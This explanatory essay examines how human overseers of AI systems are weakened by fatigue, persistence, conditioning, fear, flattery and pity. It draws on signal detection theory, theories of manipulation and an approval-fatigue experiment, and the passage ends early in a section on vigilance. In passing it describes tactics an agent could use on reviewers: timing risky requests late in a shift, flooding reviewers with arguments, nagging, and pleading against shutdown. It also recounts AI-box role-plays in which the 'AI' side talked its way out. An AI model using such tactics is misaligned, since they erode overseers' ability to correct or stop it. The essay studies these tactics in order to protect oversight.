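# Pressure on the Overseers of AI That Does Not Work Through Arguments: Fatigue, Persistence, Conditioning and Emotional Provocation

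## What the overseers of AI systems do, and why their condition matters

Human oversight of AI means people watch what an AI system does and have the power to correct or stop it. Developers and regulators rely on it to catch errors that testing missed. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure human oversight of AI*, describe the work as noticing inaccurate outputs, malfunctions and unsafe states, then responding by overwriting an output, taking manual control, halting the system, or calling in someone who can repair it. An overseer is anyone who limits what an AI system does by approving, reviewing or rating its work, or by having the power to stop it. Many overseers are the system's users and would not think of themselves as having a safety job.

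Overseers sometimes decide badly because someone gave them a bad argument or false information. They can also decide badly without hearing any argument, because they are tired, upset, sick of being asked, or no longer expect to find anything wrong.

### The jobs

An AI agent is a program that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Some agents stop to ask for permission. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which the user must approve each command or file change before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this means a lot of clicking and leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on most individual and team plans, with manual prompts as a fallback when the check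 keeps blocking the agent.

Other overseers see only the finished work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had psychologists and computer scientists oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes to find the grading errors in two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

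Raters work earlier, while developers are still training the model. A rater might read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. A rater's lapse therefore affects what the model learns, as well as the decision at hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that the same can happen with agents already in use, if developers count a weary user's quick approval as a sign of success.

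Some overseers look after shared projects. A volunteer who maintains a free software library receives a proposed change from a stranger, who may be an AI agent, and either merges it into the code that everyone downloads or rejects it. The maintainer did not ask for this work and usually has no control over the agent beyond refusing the change.

Finally, a few people decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and whether to shut it down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the pause as a good sign and argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

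These people probably wear down in different ways. A programmer may face hundreds of permission prompts in a day, and an executive perhaps a handful of release decisions in a year. So few decisions can hardly wear the executive down, but months of pressure from colleagues and competitors might.

### The threat model

A threat model is a structured account of how a system could fail if someone worked against it. Ditz and colleagues describe how security engineers build one in four steps: they map the system and what needs protecting, list the threats, choose countermeasures, and then check for gaps. When pressure bypasses argument, the threat is that it changes the person judging the AI system's action while the evidence about that action stays the same.

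Suppose an agent requests permission to delete a folder at nine in the morning, then makes an identical request at the end of the reviewer's long shift, after two hundred harmless requests. If the reviewer refuses the first and approves the second, the difference came from a change in the reviewer. Influence that works by changing the overseer's condition is called state-based influence.

Ditz and colleagues adopt four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer must understand the system and the effects of intervening (epistemic access), be able to change what the system does (causal power), be in command of their own actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Ditz and colleagues give fatigue, intoxication and threats from another person as examples of what can undermine self-control. But when they go through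 the threats to oversight one at a time, the only ones they link to self-control are stolen login details and coercion. They do not list fatigue as something an adversary could cause.

That seems like an understandable omission, since security analysts usually start from an attacker, but here there may not be one. A badly planned rota can exhaust a reviewer, and so can an agent that makes a great many requests only because its task has many steps.

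### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, distinguishes two things that "the reviewer got worse" can mean. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a detection task, in which lapses of attention or motivation can make an overseer miss the cues.

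In this example, a reviewer faces 1,000 requests from an agent, and 100 of them are bad. The reviewer can stop a bad request (a hit) or approve it (a miss), and can stop a good request (a false alarm) or approve it (a correct pass). The numbers below are invented.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
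| Laxer standard, same eye | 70 | 30 | 19 | 881 | 2.56 | 0.75 |
| Duller eye, same standard | 70 | 30 | 270 | 630 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells bad requests from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling a request bad. Write $H$ for the share of bad requests that the reviewer stops and $F$ for the share of good requests that the reviewer stops. Then

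$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$. For the fresh reviewer $H$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.1, which gives a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of zero. A $d'$ of zero would mean that the reviewer stops good and bad requests at the same rate. The sign of $c$ is easy to get backwards: a positive value means that the reviewer wants more evidence before stopping anything, so it marks the lenient reviewer.

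Both weakened reviewers let 30 bad requests through, compared with 10 for the fresh one, but they need different remedies. The lax reviewer can still tell good requests from bad, so a stricter standard would bring hits and false alarms back to their old levels. A stricter standard would help much less with the reviewer who has become worse at telling them apart, who would have to stop about 530 of the 900 good requests to get back to 90 hits. That reviewer needs rest, training or better information.

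Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches bad requests. The fresh reviewer judges 900 of 1,000 requests correctly and the lax one 951, even though the lax one misses three times as many bad requests. The lax reviewer scores higher by rarely stopping good requests, which make up most of the total.

Approval rates alone don't show how well people review requests either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A flawless reviewer would approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that people still object when something engages them, but a plan also contains much more to disagree with than a routine command does. To tell careful review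 from reflexive clicking, someone has to know which requests were bad.

Even then, there may be too few bad cases for a reliable estimate. If a reviewer catches four out of four, $H$ is 1 and $z(H)$ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of bad cases. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. It also advises pooling several tests before estimating anyone's sensitivity.

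A lenient criterion is not a mistake in itself. The same paper gives the rule for the best one. A reviewer should stop a request when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times likelier to come from a bad request than from a good one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{\text{value of a correct pass} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a hit} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

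With 900 good requests and 100 bad ones, the first fraction is 9. If judging a bad request correctly matters nine times as much as judging a good one correctly, $\beta^*$ is 1, which is the fresh reviewer's threshold. The lax reviewer's threshold is about 6.9 (in the usual form of the model, $\beta = e^{d'c}$). That would be right if a bad request mattered only about 1.3 times as much as a good one, but nobody has reassessed the stakes.

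*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports something close to a change in criterion without a change in sensitivity. In the study, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without further help, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But the groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 units lower than that of people working alone. The group with tools but no recommendation showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no steadier than anyone else's.

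The participants were laypeople who each did 20 word puzzles, and none of them was overseeing anything dangerous. Recommendations from a system that is right 70% of the time are also evidence, so the experiment does not isolate a change in the person's condition. It does show that people's standards can shift while their accuracy scores stay level.

### Where the worry comes from

Concern about the condition of human monitors is much older than AI agents. Writing about chemical plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator's skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced,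 yet must take over exactly when something unusual has gone wrong.

Watching is hard too. Bainbridge, citing wartime-era research on vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer is used because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking those decisions has "an impossible task". Bainbridge called the work "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process back to manual.

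As automation improves, operators get less practice, and the rare intervention demands more of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same applies to AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, and some of its support comes from programmers' own accounts of losing attention. Still, it is not obvious why overseeing agents would be an exception to a problem that plant operators had forty years ago.

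A second line of worry began with the question of whether a very capable AI could be contained if it could only exchange text with one person. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, started testing this by role-play. Yudkowsky played the AI, and a sceptic played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Yudkowsky lists two games, one in March against Nathan Russell with $10 at stake and one in July against David McFadzean with $20. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. The agreed minimum was two hours, but Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that the second game took about four. Yudkowsky later reported three more games for higher stakes, of which the AI side won one and lost two.

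The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers were persuaded by good arguments or worn down by a long conversation. Five games with the same person playing the AI would be weak evidence even if the conversations were public, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, the results make it harder to insist that a person who has resolved to say no will keep saying it.

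Lawmakers have since addressed one part of the problem in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to deliver these systems in a way that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. After an amendment in July 2026, the rules do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

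Article 14 asks for awareness of automation bias but does not mention fatigue, workload or repeated requests. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be worn out. The EU's data protection supervisor cautions in a paper on automated decisions (EDPS (2025)) that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Article 14 does contain one measure that relies less on any single person's condition. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

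## Influence through reasons and influence through the overseer's condition

A decision depends on what there is to weigh and on the condition of the person weighing it. Write this as

$$D = f(E, S)$$

where $D$ is the overseer's decision, $E$ is the evidence and arguments, and $S$ is the overseer's state at the time. $E$ includes the facts about a request, the case for and against it, and the consequences of each answer. $S$ includes alertness, patience, mood, attachment and habit. The function $f$ stands for whatever is stable in how this person turns evidence into decisions, such as expertise, values, and the biases they have even on a good day.

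Reason-based influence changes $D$ by changing $E$, and the new considerations may be true or false. State-based influence changes $D$ by changing $S$ while $E$ stays fixed.

$E$ has to mean the evidence presented to the overseer, whether or not they notice it. Suppose a log contains a warning on line 40 and a tired reviewer skims past it. If $E$ included only what the reviewer noticed, every lapse of attention would count as a difference in evidence, even when fatigue caused it.

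A spiked drink is a nearly pure case of state-based influence, because it gives the drinker no reason to do anything but changes how they weigh reasons. *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) uses this comparison to argue against marketing that takes advantage of people whose willpower has run low. That argument relies on "ego depletion", the theory that willpower is a limited store that people use up. A large replication effort in 2016 found little or no effect, which casts some doubt on the theory. But the definition above does not depend on it, since a reviewer who has been awake for 30 hours is impaired whether or not willpower is a store.

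Under this definition, state-based influence can occur without anyone being at fault and without a bad outcome. Examples include an alarm that wakes a dozing operator and coffee that keeps an operator alert.

### The rested-self test

An overseer's condition has changed a decision if the same person, rested, calm and unhurried, would have decided differently on the same evidence.

The reviewer who refused the folder deletion in the morning and approved it in the evening saw two hundred harmless requests in between. Those requests are some evidence that the agent is reliable, so the imagined rested reviewer has to know about them too. If that reviewer would still refuse, the evening approval came from the long shift.

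"Unhurried" needs similar care. If a server really will fail in ten minutes, the deadline is a fact about the situation and belongs in $E$. The rested reviewer knows about it and may well approve quickly for that reason. The test removes the feeling of being rushed and the mistakes that come with it.

Nobody can rerun a decision with the reviewer in a different condition, but a supervisor can approximate this by showing the reviewer the same request after a night's sleep or giving it to a fresh colleague. A single reversal proves little, because reviewers remember their earlier answers and colleagues disagree for many reasons. A pattern is more convincing. If requests arrive in random order and approval of the bad ones rises through every shift, differences in the evidence are unlikely to explain the increase.

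A night's sleep removes tiredness and most anger, but not a habit of clicking "approve" or a year's attachment to a chatbot. For those, it is better to compare the overseer with the same person before the habit or attachment formed, or with a similar person who never developed one.

The test shows what influenced a decision, not whether the decision was right. Rested reviewers make mistakes, and an irritable reviewer who rejects everything after six o'clock may stop a dangerous request that a rested one would have approved.

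Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes a case that the rested-self test seems to miss. Someone is dithering between two options and will certainly choose the better one. A friend, worried that the chance will pass, prods and rushes them until they shout that they'll take the better option. Cohen regards this as manipulation by pressure, although the person made no mistake. The pressure changed only the timing of the choice. For an overseer, however, "not yet" is a possible answer, so a reviewer who gives it up under harassment has changed their decision, even if they would have approved the request the next day.

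### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most philosophical work on this kind of influence calls it manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons. He could instead nag her continually, make her feel guilty, heighten one of her fears, threaten to sulk, or exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do. Exaggeration changes $E$, while guilt and nagging work at least partly on $S$, so the everyday word "manipulation" covers both channels. The entry groups most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

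#### Bypassing reason

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation, the way people imagine subliminal advertising works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's tactics would qualify, because Tonya is still thinking while he nags her. A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence. That would cover a flood of requests if the reviewer doesn't realise how tired they have become, but not nagging, which is hard to miss. A still looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

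Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges the popular view that manipulation must either bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, which are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, compare options, and act on one's own judgement. One way to subvert these capacities is what Gorin calls active interference: directly producing psychological states that are incompatible with their proper functioning. In Gorin's example, officials frighten the public and then push through a security bill while citizens are too afraid to assess it. Severe tiredness also stops people from assessing things properly, so of all the accounts here, active interference fits exhaustion best.

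Gorin does not accept active interference as a definition of manipulation, because some manipulators create no such state. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that 10% of people die from a treatment, rather than that 90% survive, exploits a bias the patient already had. Gorin also argues that someone can manipulate a target without impairing the target's reasoning. In one example, a candidate who cares only about global warming campaigns on popular policies to win the election, argues for them well, and then uses the office to pursue climate policies that most of her voters oppose. The voters had good reasons to support her platform, but Gorin still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose her arguments for their effect and did not care whether they were sound.

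If that is right, some manipulation works entirely through reasons, and the rested-self test would not detect it, because a well-rested voter would have voted for her too.

In later work, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Cohen finds this too broad, because a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either. Cohen also doubts that the definition can identify which ulterior motives matter. For example, David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. His motive seems harmless if Dina asked him for advice, but he seems manipulative if he sought her out knowing that she was interested in him. People can tell the two cases apart, but not by applying the definition.

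#### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires follow the person's view of what there is reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is ideal for that person. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jack reminds Jill, who is easier to bully when she is anxious, that her employer may be about to lay people off. The reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays.

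The trickery account handles emotional provocation well. It also handles conditioning, which Noggle illustrates with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. The account has more trouble with exhaustion, because a tired reviewer need not have a false belief, an irrational desire or an unsuitable emotion. Cholbi (2014), in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation*, comes closest to filling this gap by arguing that people with depleted self-control are easier to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the trickery account could cover such cases by adding faulty intentions to its list. A reply to Cholbi, *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, objects that the experiments did not control for people's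 considered judgement. Similarly, an overseer who gives in after a long argument may simply have changed their mind.

A larger problem here is that Noggle's account depends on what the influencer believes and intends. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student in a way meant to stop her thinking clearly, sincerely believing that unthinking submission is ideal for the student. On Noggle's account this may not be manipulation, which Werner finds hard to accept. The account would also not count it as manipulation when an agent sends a reviewer hundreds of requests because its task has hundreds of steps, since nobody is trying to lead the reviewer astray.

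Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* drops the requirement of bad intent and defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Manipulation can therefore be unintentional, and the definition could cover a developer who picks whichever approval screen gets the most approvals without asking whether users understand what they approve. The definition may also be too broad. The pat on the shoulder that Cohen uses against Gorin seems to be a problem for Klenk too, since people don't pat shoulders to reveal reasons.

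#### Pressure

Accounts in the third family treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, in which the manipulator makes refusing worse for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an early example from medical ethics, in which a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. These accounts easily cover nagging and sulking, which accounts based on trickery have trouble explaining.

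Exhaustion from the volume of requests is mostly not pressure, because nobody punishes the tired reviewer for refusing the two-hundredth request. There is pressure only if refusing takes more work than approving, for example because a refusal needs a written explanation and an approval needs one click.

Cohen raises a different objection, that the amount of pressure does not distinguish manipulation from coercion. A gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes is coercing you. A bored millionaire who offers you a million dollars for them is toying with you, but his offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat.

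Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, tries to unify pressure and trickery by proposing that manipulative pressure works only when the target acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. Both kinds of manipulation are then attempts to get someone to make a mistake. This account fits an overseer who says yes to get some peace while still believing the answer should be no. It fits a dulled overseer less well, because a reviewer who no longer notices the fault in a request believes the request is fine, and so does not act against their better judgement by approving it. In signal detection terms, akrasia might describe some lapses in the standard a reviewer applies, but not a loss of sensitivity.

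Pressure can also work on people who seem to make no mistake. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a couple who disagree about a family camping trip. During the discussion, one parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The other parent agrees rather than disappoint them. Barnhill sets this case aside as manipulation of the situation rather than the person. Cohen uses it against Noggle, because giving in was perfectly sensible once the children were cheering.

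Cohen eventually gives up on defining manipulation and treats it as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees. That may be right, but anyone responsible for an overseer can leave the question open. They need to know whether the overseer would make the same decision after a night's sleep, and they can ask this even when the pressure comes from an agent with no intentions or from a badly planned rota.

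### Deception, coercion and nudging

**Deception** puts something false into $E$. A forged test report will fool a rested reviewer as well as a tired one, and the remedy is better evidence. Deception and manipulation overlap only partly. Cohen describes a grumpy man who doesn't want to talk and, when a stranger asks him for directions, says "No clue!" He has lied, but it would be odd to say he manipulated the stranger.

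Another of Cohen's examples uses only true statements. You want X to be furious with Y, and you know that X will suspect Y as soon as X hears about a certain blunder. So you report the blunder first and mention only a few sentences later that Z was responsible. By then X is angry with Y, and the truth does not fully undo that anger. X ends up with all the facts, the same ones any other order would have given, but $S$ is different.

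**Coercion** works by changing the consequences of the overseer's answer. If someone threatens to publish a reviewer's private messages unless the reviewer approves a request, the reviewer has a reason to approve it. It is a bad reason, unrelated to whether the request is safe, but even a rested and calm person might act on it. Threats usually frighten people as well, and fear can push them to do more than the threat gives them reason to do. For example, a reviewer might panic and approve five other requests that the blackmailer never mentioned.

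Sunstein's word "sludge", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be, at first describes influence through reasons. A ten-page form for refusing a request gives everybody a reason not to refuse, because refusing takes more work. After the fifth form, it also tires the reviewer.

**Nudging** means steering people's choices by arranging how the options appear, without forbidding any of them. For example, a cafeteria might put salad at eye level, or a surgeon might quote the survival rate instead of the death rate. These methods generally rely on tendencies that people have all the time, so a rested person will respond to them too. In the notation above, they exploit $f$. The rested-self test therefore has to hold wording and layout fixed along with the evidence. Otherwise, it cannot separate the effect of a pre-selected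 "approve" button from the effect of a long day. The two effects can also combine, since a tired person is probably more likely to accept whatever option is already selected.

### Hard cases

#### A thousand sound arguments

Suppose an agent supports its request with a thousand sound arguments, more than anyone has time to read. Noggle's 1996 paper lists flooding someone's attention with irrelevant information as a form of manipulation, and Cohen adds that an excess of relevant information can also be manipulative. Barnhill gives an example that borrows from the political theorist Robert Goodin. A member of Congress makes a speech full of obscure programmes and acronyms, then holds up a chart with one red line pointing down and announces that the bill will sink the economy. The audience accepts the simple conclusion because it is the only thing they can follow.

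The word "unhurried" matters most here. If the reviewer who approved the request in five minutes would also approve it after a month of reading everything, the arguments were good enough, although the reviewer didn't know that at the time. If they would instead find a serious problem on page 600, the five-minute approval came from being overwhelmed.

The number of arguments for a position is very weak evidence when a language model wrote them, because it can produce a thousand in minutes for either side. Quantity is sometimes better evidence with human authors, since writing that many arguments takes effort and people rarely bother for a bad cause. The sensible response to a file too long for anyone to read is to refuse it or ask for a shorter one, but embarrassment can keep a reviewer from doing so. Cohen mentions someone who presents a valid formal proof, expecting that the listener will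 fail to follow it and be too ashamed to admit this.

#### Nagging, when agreeing would make it stop

A parent who buys the phone so that the teenager will stop asking has acted for a reason, even if that reason is peace and quiet. Nagging therefore seems to belong in $E$ with the threats.

Nagging works partly as a mild threat does, by giving people a burden to avoid. A rested maintainer of a software project might receive one polite request, know that fifty more will follow, and calmly decide that resisting isn't worth it. Another maintainer might be willing to put up with all fifty when fresh but give in at the thirtieth, when only twenty remain. The remaining burden is smaller by then, but the maintainer's patience has worn down, so this part of the influence is state-based.

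Most real nagging probably works partly through reasons and partly through the overseer's condition. The test can separate the two if the rested person also knows that more requests are coming. The thirtieth request may also contain a new argument, which might simply have convinced the maintainer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes continuing to offer rational arguments after being told they are unwelcome as excessive and rude, but probably not manipulative.

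#### A true message that frightens

Fear often helps people see what matters. Noggle points out that fear makes someone notice the tornado coming their way. So a reviewer who becomes frightened when they learn that a hospital's backup power is failing has not necessarily lost any judgement.

One test is to give the same facts to a calm reviewer in flat language. If the reviewer makes the same decision, the facts were enough, but if only the frightening version gets approval, fear contributed to the decision. Flat language can also mislead, since a reader may not grasp from a dry sentence how bad things are. For the test to be fair, the reviewer should get the facts in whatever form makes them properly understood, and people will disagree about what form that is. Jack's remark to Jill is easier to judge because the layoffs, though real, have no bearing on the holidays, however they are described.

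#### A plea that may report real suffering

Suppose an AI system begs its overseer not to shut it down and describes its distress. If the system can suffer, this is important evidence, and ignoring it would be a moral mistake. If it can't, the same words may arouse the same pity even though the system isn't suffering.

Noggle does not count every emotional appeal as manipulation. A vivid description of starving children can make a listener give their suffering the weight it deserves. Barnhill describes two cases in which Janice's father repeats himself all weekend and she acts out of guilt. In the first, he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she takes her holiday in Brazil, and she cancels it. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and she returns it after her father tells her that this was wrong. Barnhill calls only the first manipulation, and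 the obvious difference is that Janice's guilt is warranted in the second.

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether pity is an appropriate response to an AI system. The rested-self test can't resolve this, but it can distinguish an overseer who thinks the next morning that the plea raised a serious question from one who just couldn't bear to press the button. Even that distinction is not fully reliable, because pity may be part of how people recognise suffering, and a calm overseer might underrate the suffering.

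#### Flattery

Flattery need not be false or deceptive. Cohen describes someone who praises a colleague at every opportunity because the colleague goes out of her way to help people who flatter her. The flatterer only praises things they truly admire.

Barnhill compares two fictional advisers who want a president to approve the same harsh policies. One plays on the president's self-image, praising him as the kind of man who makes tough decisions. The other tells him that looking tough will help him get re-elected. Barnhill considers only the first manipulative. The second may be cynical, but the president can check the claim about votes.

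Praise for an overseer's attention to detail is, at most, evidence about the overseer, not about whether the request is safe. If the overseer would have checked the request more carefully without the compliment, the warm feeling affected the decision, even if the compliment was deserved.

### Does every influence work on both?

One objection to this distinction is that no influence works purely through reasons or purely through the overseer's condition. Reading evidence tires people, an argument is pleasant or irritating to follow depending on its quality, and bad news changes a person's mood because of what they learn from it.

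$E$ and $S$ are channels, and a single message can use both. Suppose an agent sends a long series of requests and attaches a weak argument only to the last one. The table gives made-up probabilities that a reviewer approves that last request.

| | Fresh reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 10% | 30% |
| Request with weak argument | 15% | 60% |

Together, the tiredness and the argument raise the chance of approval by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%. The argument alone would add 5 points and the tiredness alone 20. The other 25 appear only when the two combine, perhaps because a tired reviewer welcomes an excuse to say yes. The rested-self test removes the tiredness but keeps the argument, which lowers the chance from 60% to 15%. So 45 of the 50 points depend on the reviewer's state, even though the reviewer would sincerely cite the argument as the reason for approving.

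Overseers' own explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether they were influenced through reasons or through their condition. The difference also matters for what to do next, because rebutting the argument would bring the tired reviewer back to 30% at best, while rest would bring them to 15%.

All oversight tires people to some degree, and an agent has to ask for permission sometimes, but this would not excuse saving its riskiest request for the end of the shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar excuse for nudging with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

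In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that people distinguish guidance from manipulation by asking whether an action really came from the person's own free will. Byrnes argues that this picture conflicts with a scientific understanding of the brain, in which every decision has causes outside the person. Even plain facts can change what someone wants. Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no exact definition, or at least none that would help to build a safe AI.

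Byrnes thinks one proposal worth considering judges an AI's influence by what a person would decide after unlimited time to reflect in good circumstances. Under this proposal, an AI that pushes the person towards that decision is giving counsel, and one that pushes them away from it is manipulating them. Byrnes does not know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract.

The rested-self test is related to that idea but much more modest. It compares the same person in two conditions that an experimenter can partly arrange, and it requires no uncaused will or infinite reflection. However, it detects less. If an AI system slowly changed an overseer's values over several years through conversation alone, the overseer could sleep well, reread the evidence with a clear head, and give the same answer.

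## Fatigue from volume: how scrutiny declines over many approvals

Programmers who supervise AI agents often complain of approval fatigue, but their complaints don't show how many bad requests they approve. Measuring that requires planting a bad request and recording who stops it. Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026.

### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviours. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it would not run anything dangerous.

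Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943.

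The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had refused at the same rate as those who saw the command early, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. That still leaves 874 approvals that a long session can't explain. The 5% rate matters more for someone who approves hundreds of commands a day, because most of their prompts come after the fiftieth.

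Some of the fresh testers who approved the command probably didn't read it. Others may have read it and decided it couldn't hurt anything in someone else's test environment, so being rested would not have changed their answer. People guarding their own company's database might do better. But real users might also do worse, because people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

Even the fall in refusals may not be due to fatigue. Anthropic does not report assigning session lengths or the position of the dangerous command at random. If some testers clicked through prompts quickly and carelessly from the start, they would have got past fifty prompts more often than careful testers did. The late group would then contain more of them and refuse less often, even if nobody had tired. Testers may also have learned from fifty harmless prompts that bad ones are rare. Anthropic published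 the results in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out.

Anthropic gives the share of dangerous commands that testers refused but not the share of harmless ones, so it is also unclear what changed in any testers who did get worse. As an illustration, suppose fresh testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject permission prompts. The table shows two ways refusals of dangerous commands could then have fallen to 5%.

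| Testers | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused (assumed) | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Late, more lenient | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Late, less able to tell the difference | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |

Real users also seem to tire of permission prompts. They approve nearly all of them, and many have arranged to see fewer. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of users of the command-line version have written a standing rule that lets the agent run almost anything.

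People might do this because they are tired, or because they sensibly prefer to check a plan once rather than check every step. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That could help explain why users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Relying on the plan is reasonable as long as the agent follows it.

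People also approve harmful actions outside experiments. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with the automated check. This gap is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not a random sample, and people who keep manual approval may do different work from people who don't.

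### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he built to imitate their job. A hand moved around a blank clock face in regular steps, and observers had to report the occasional double step during a two-hour watch. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

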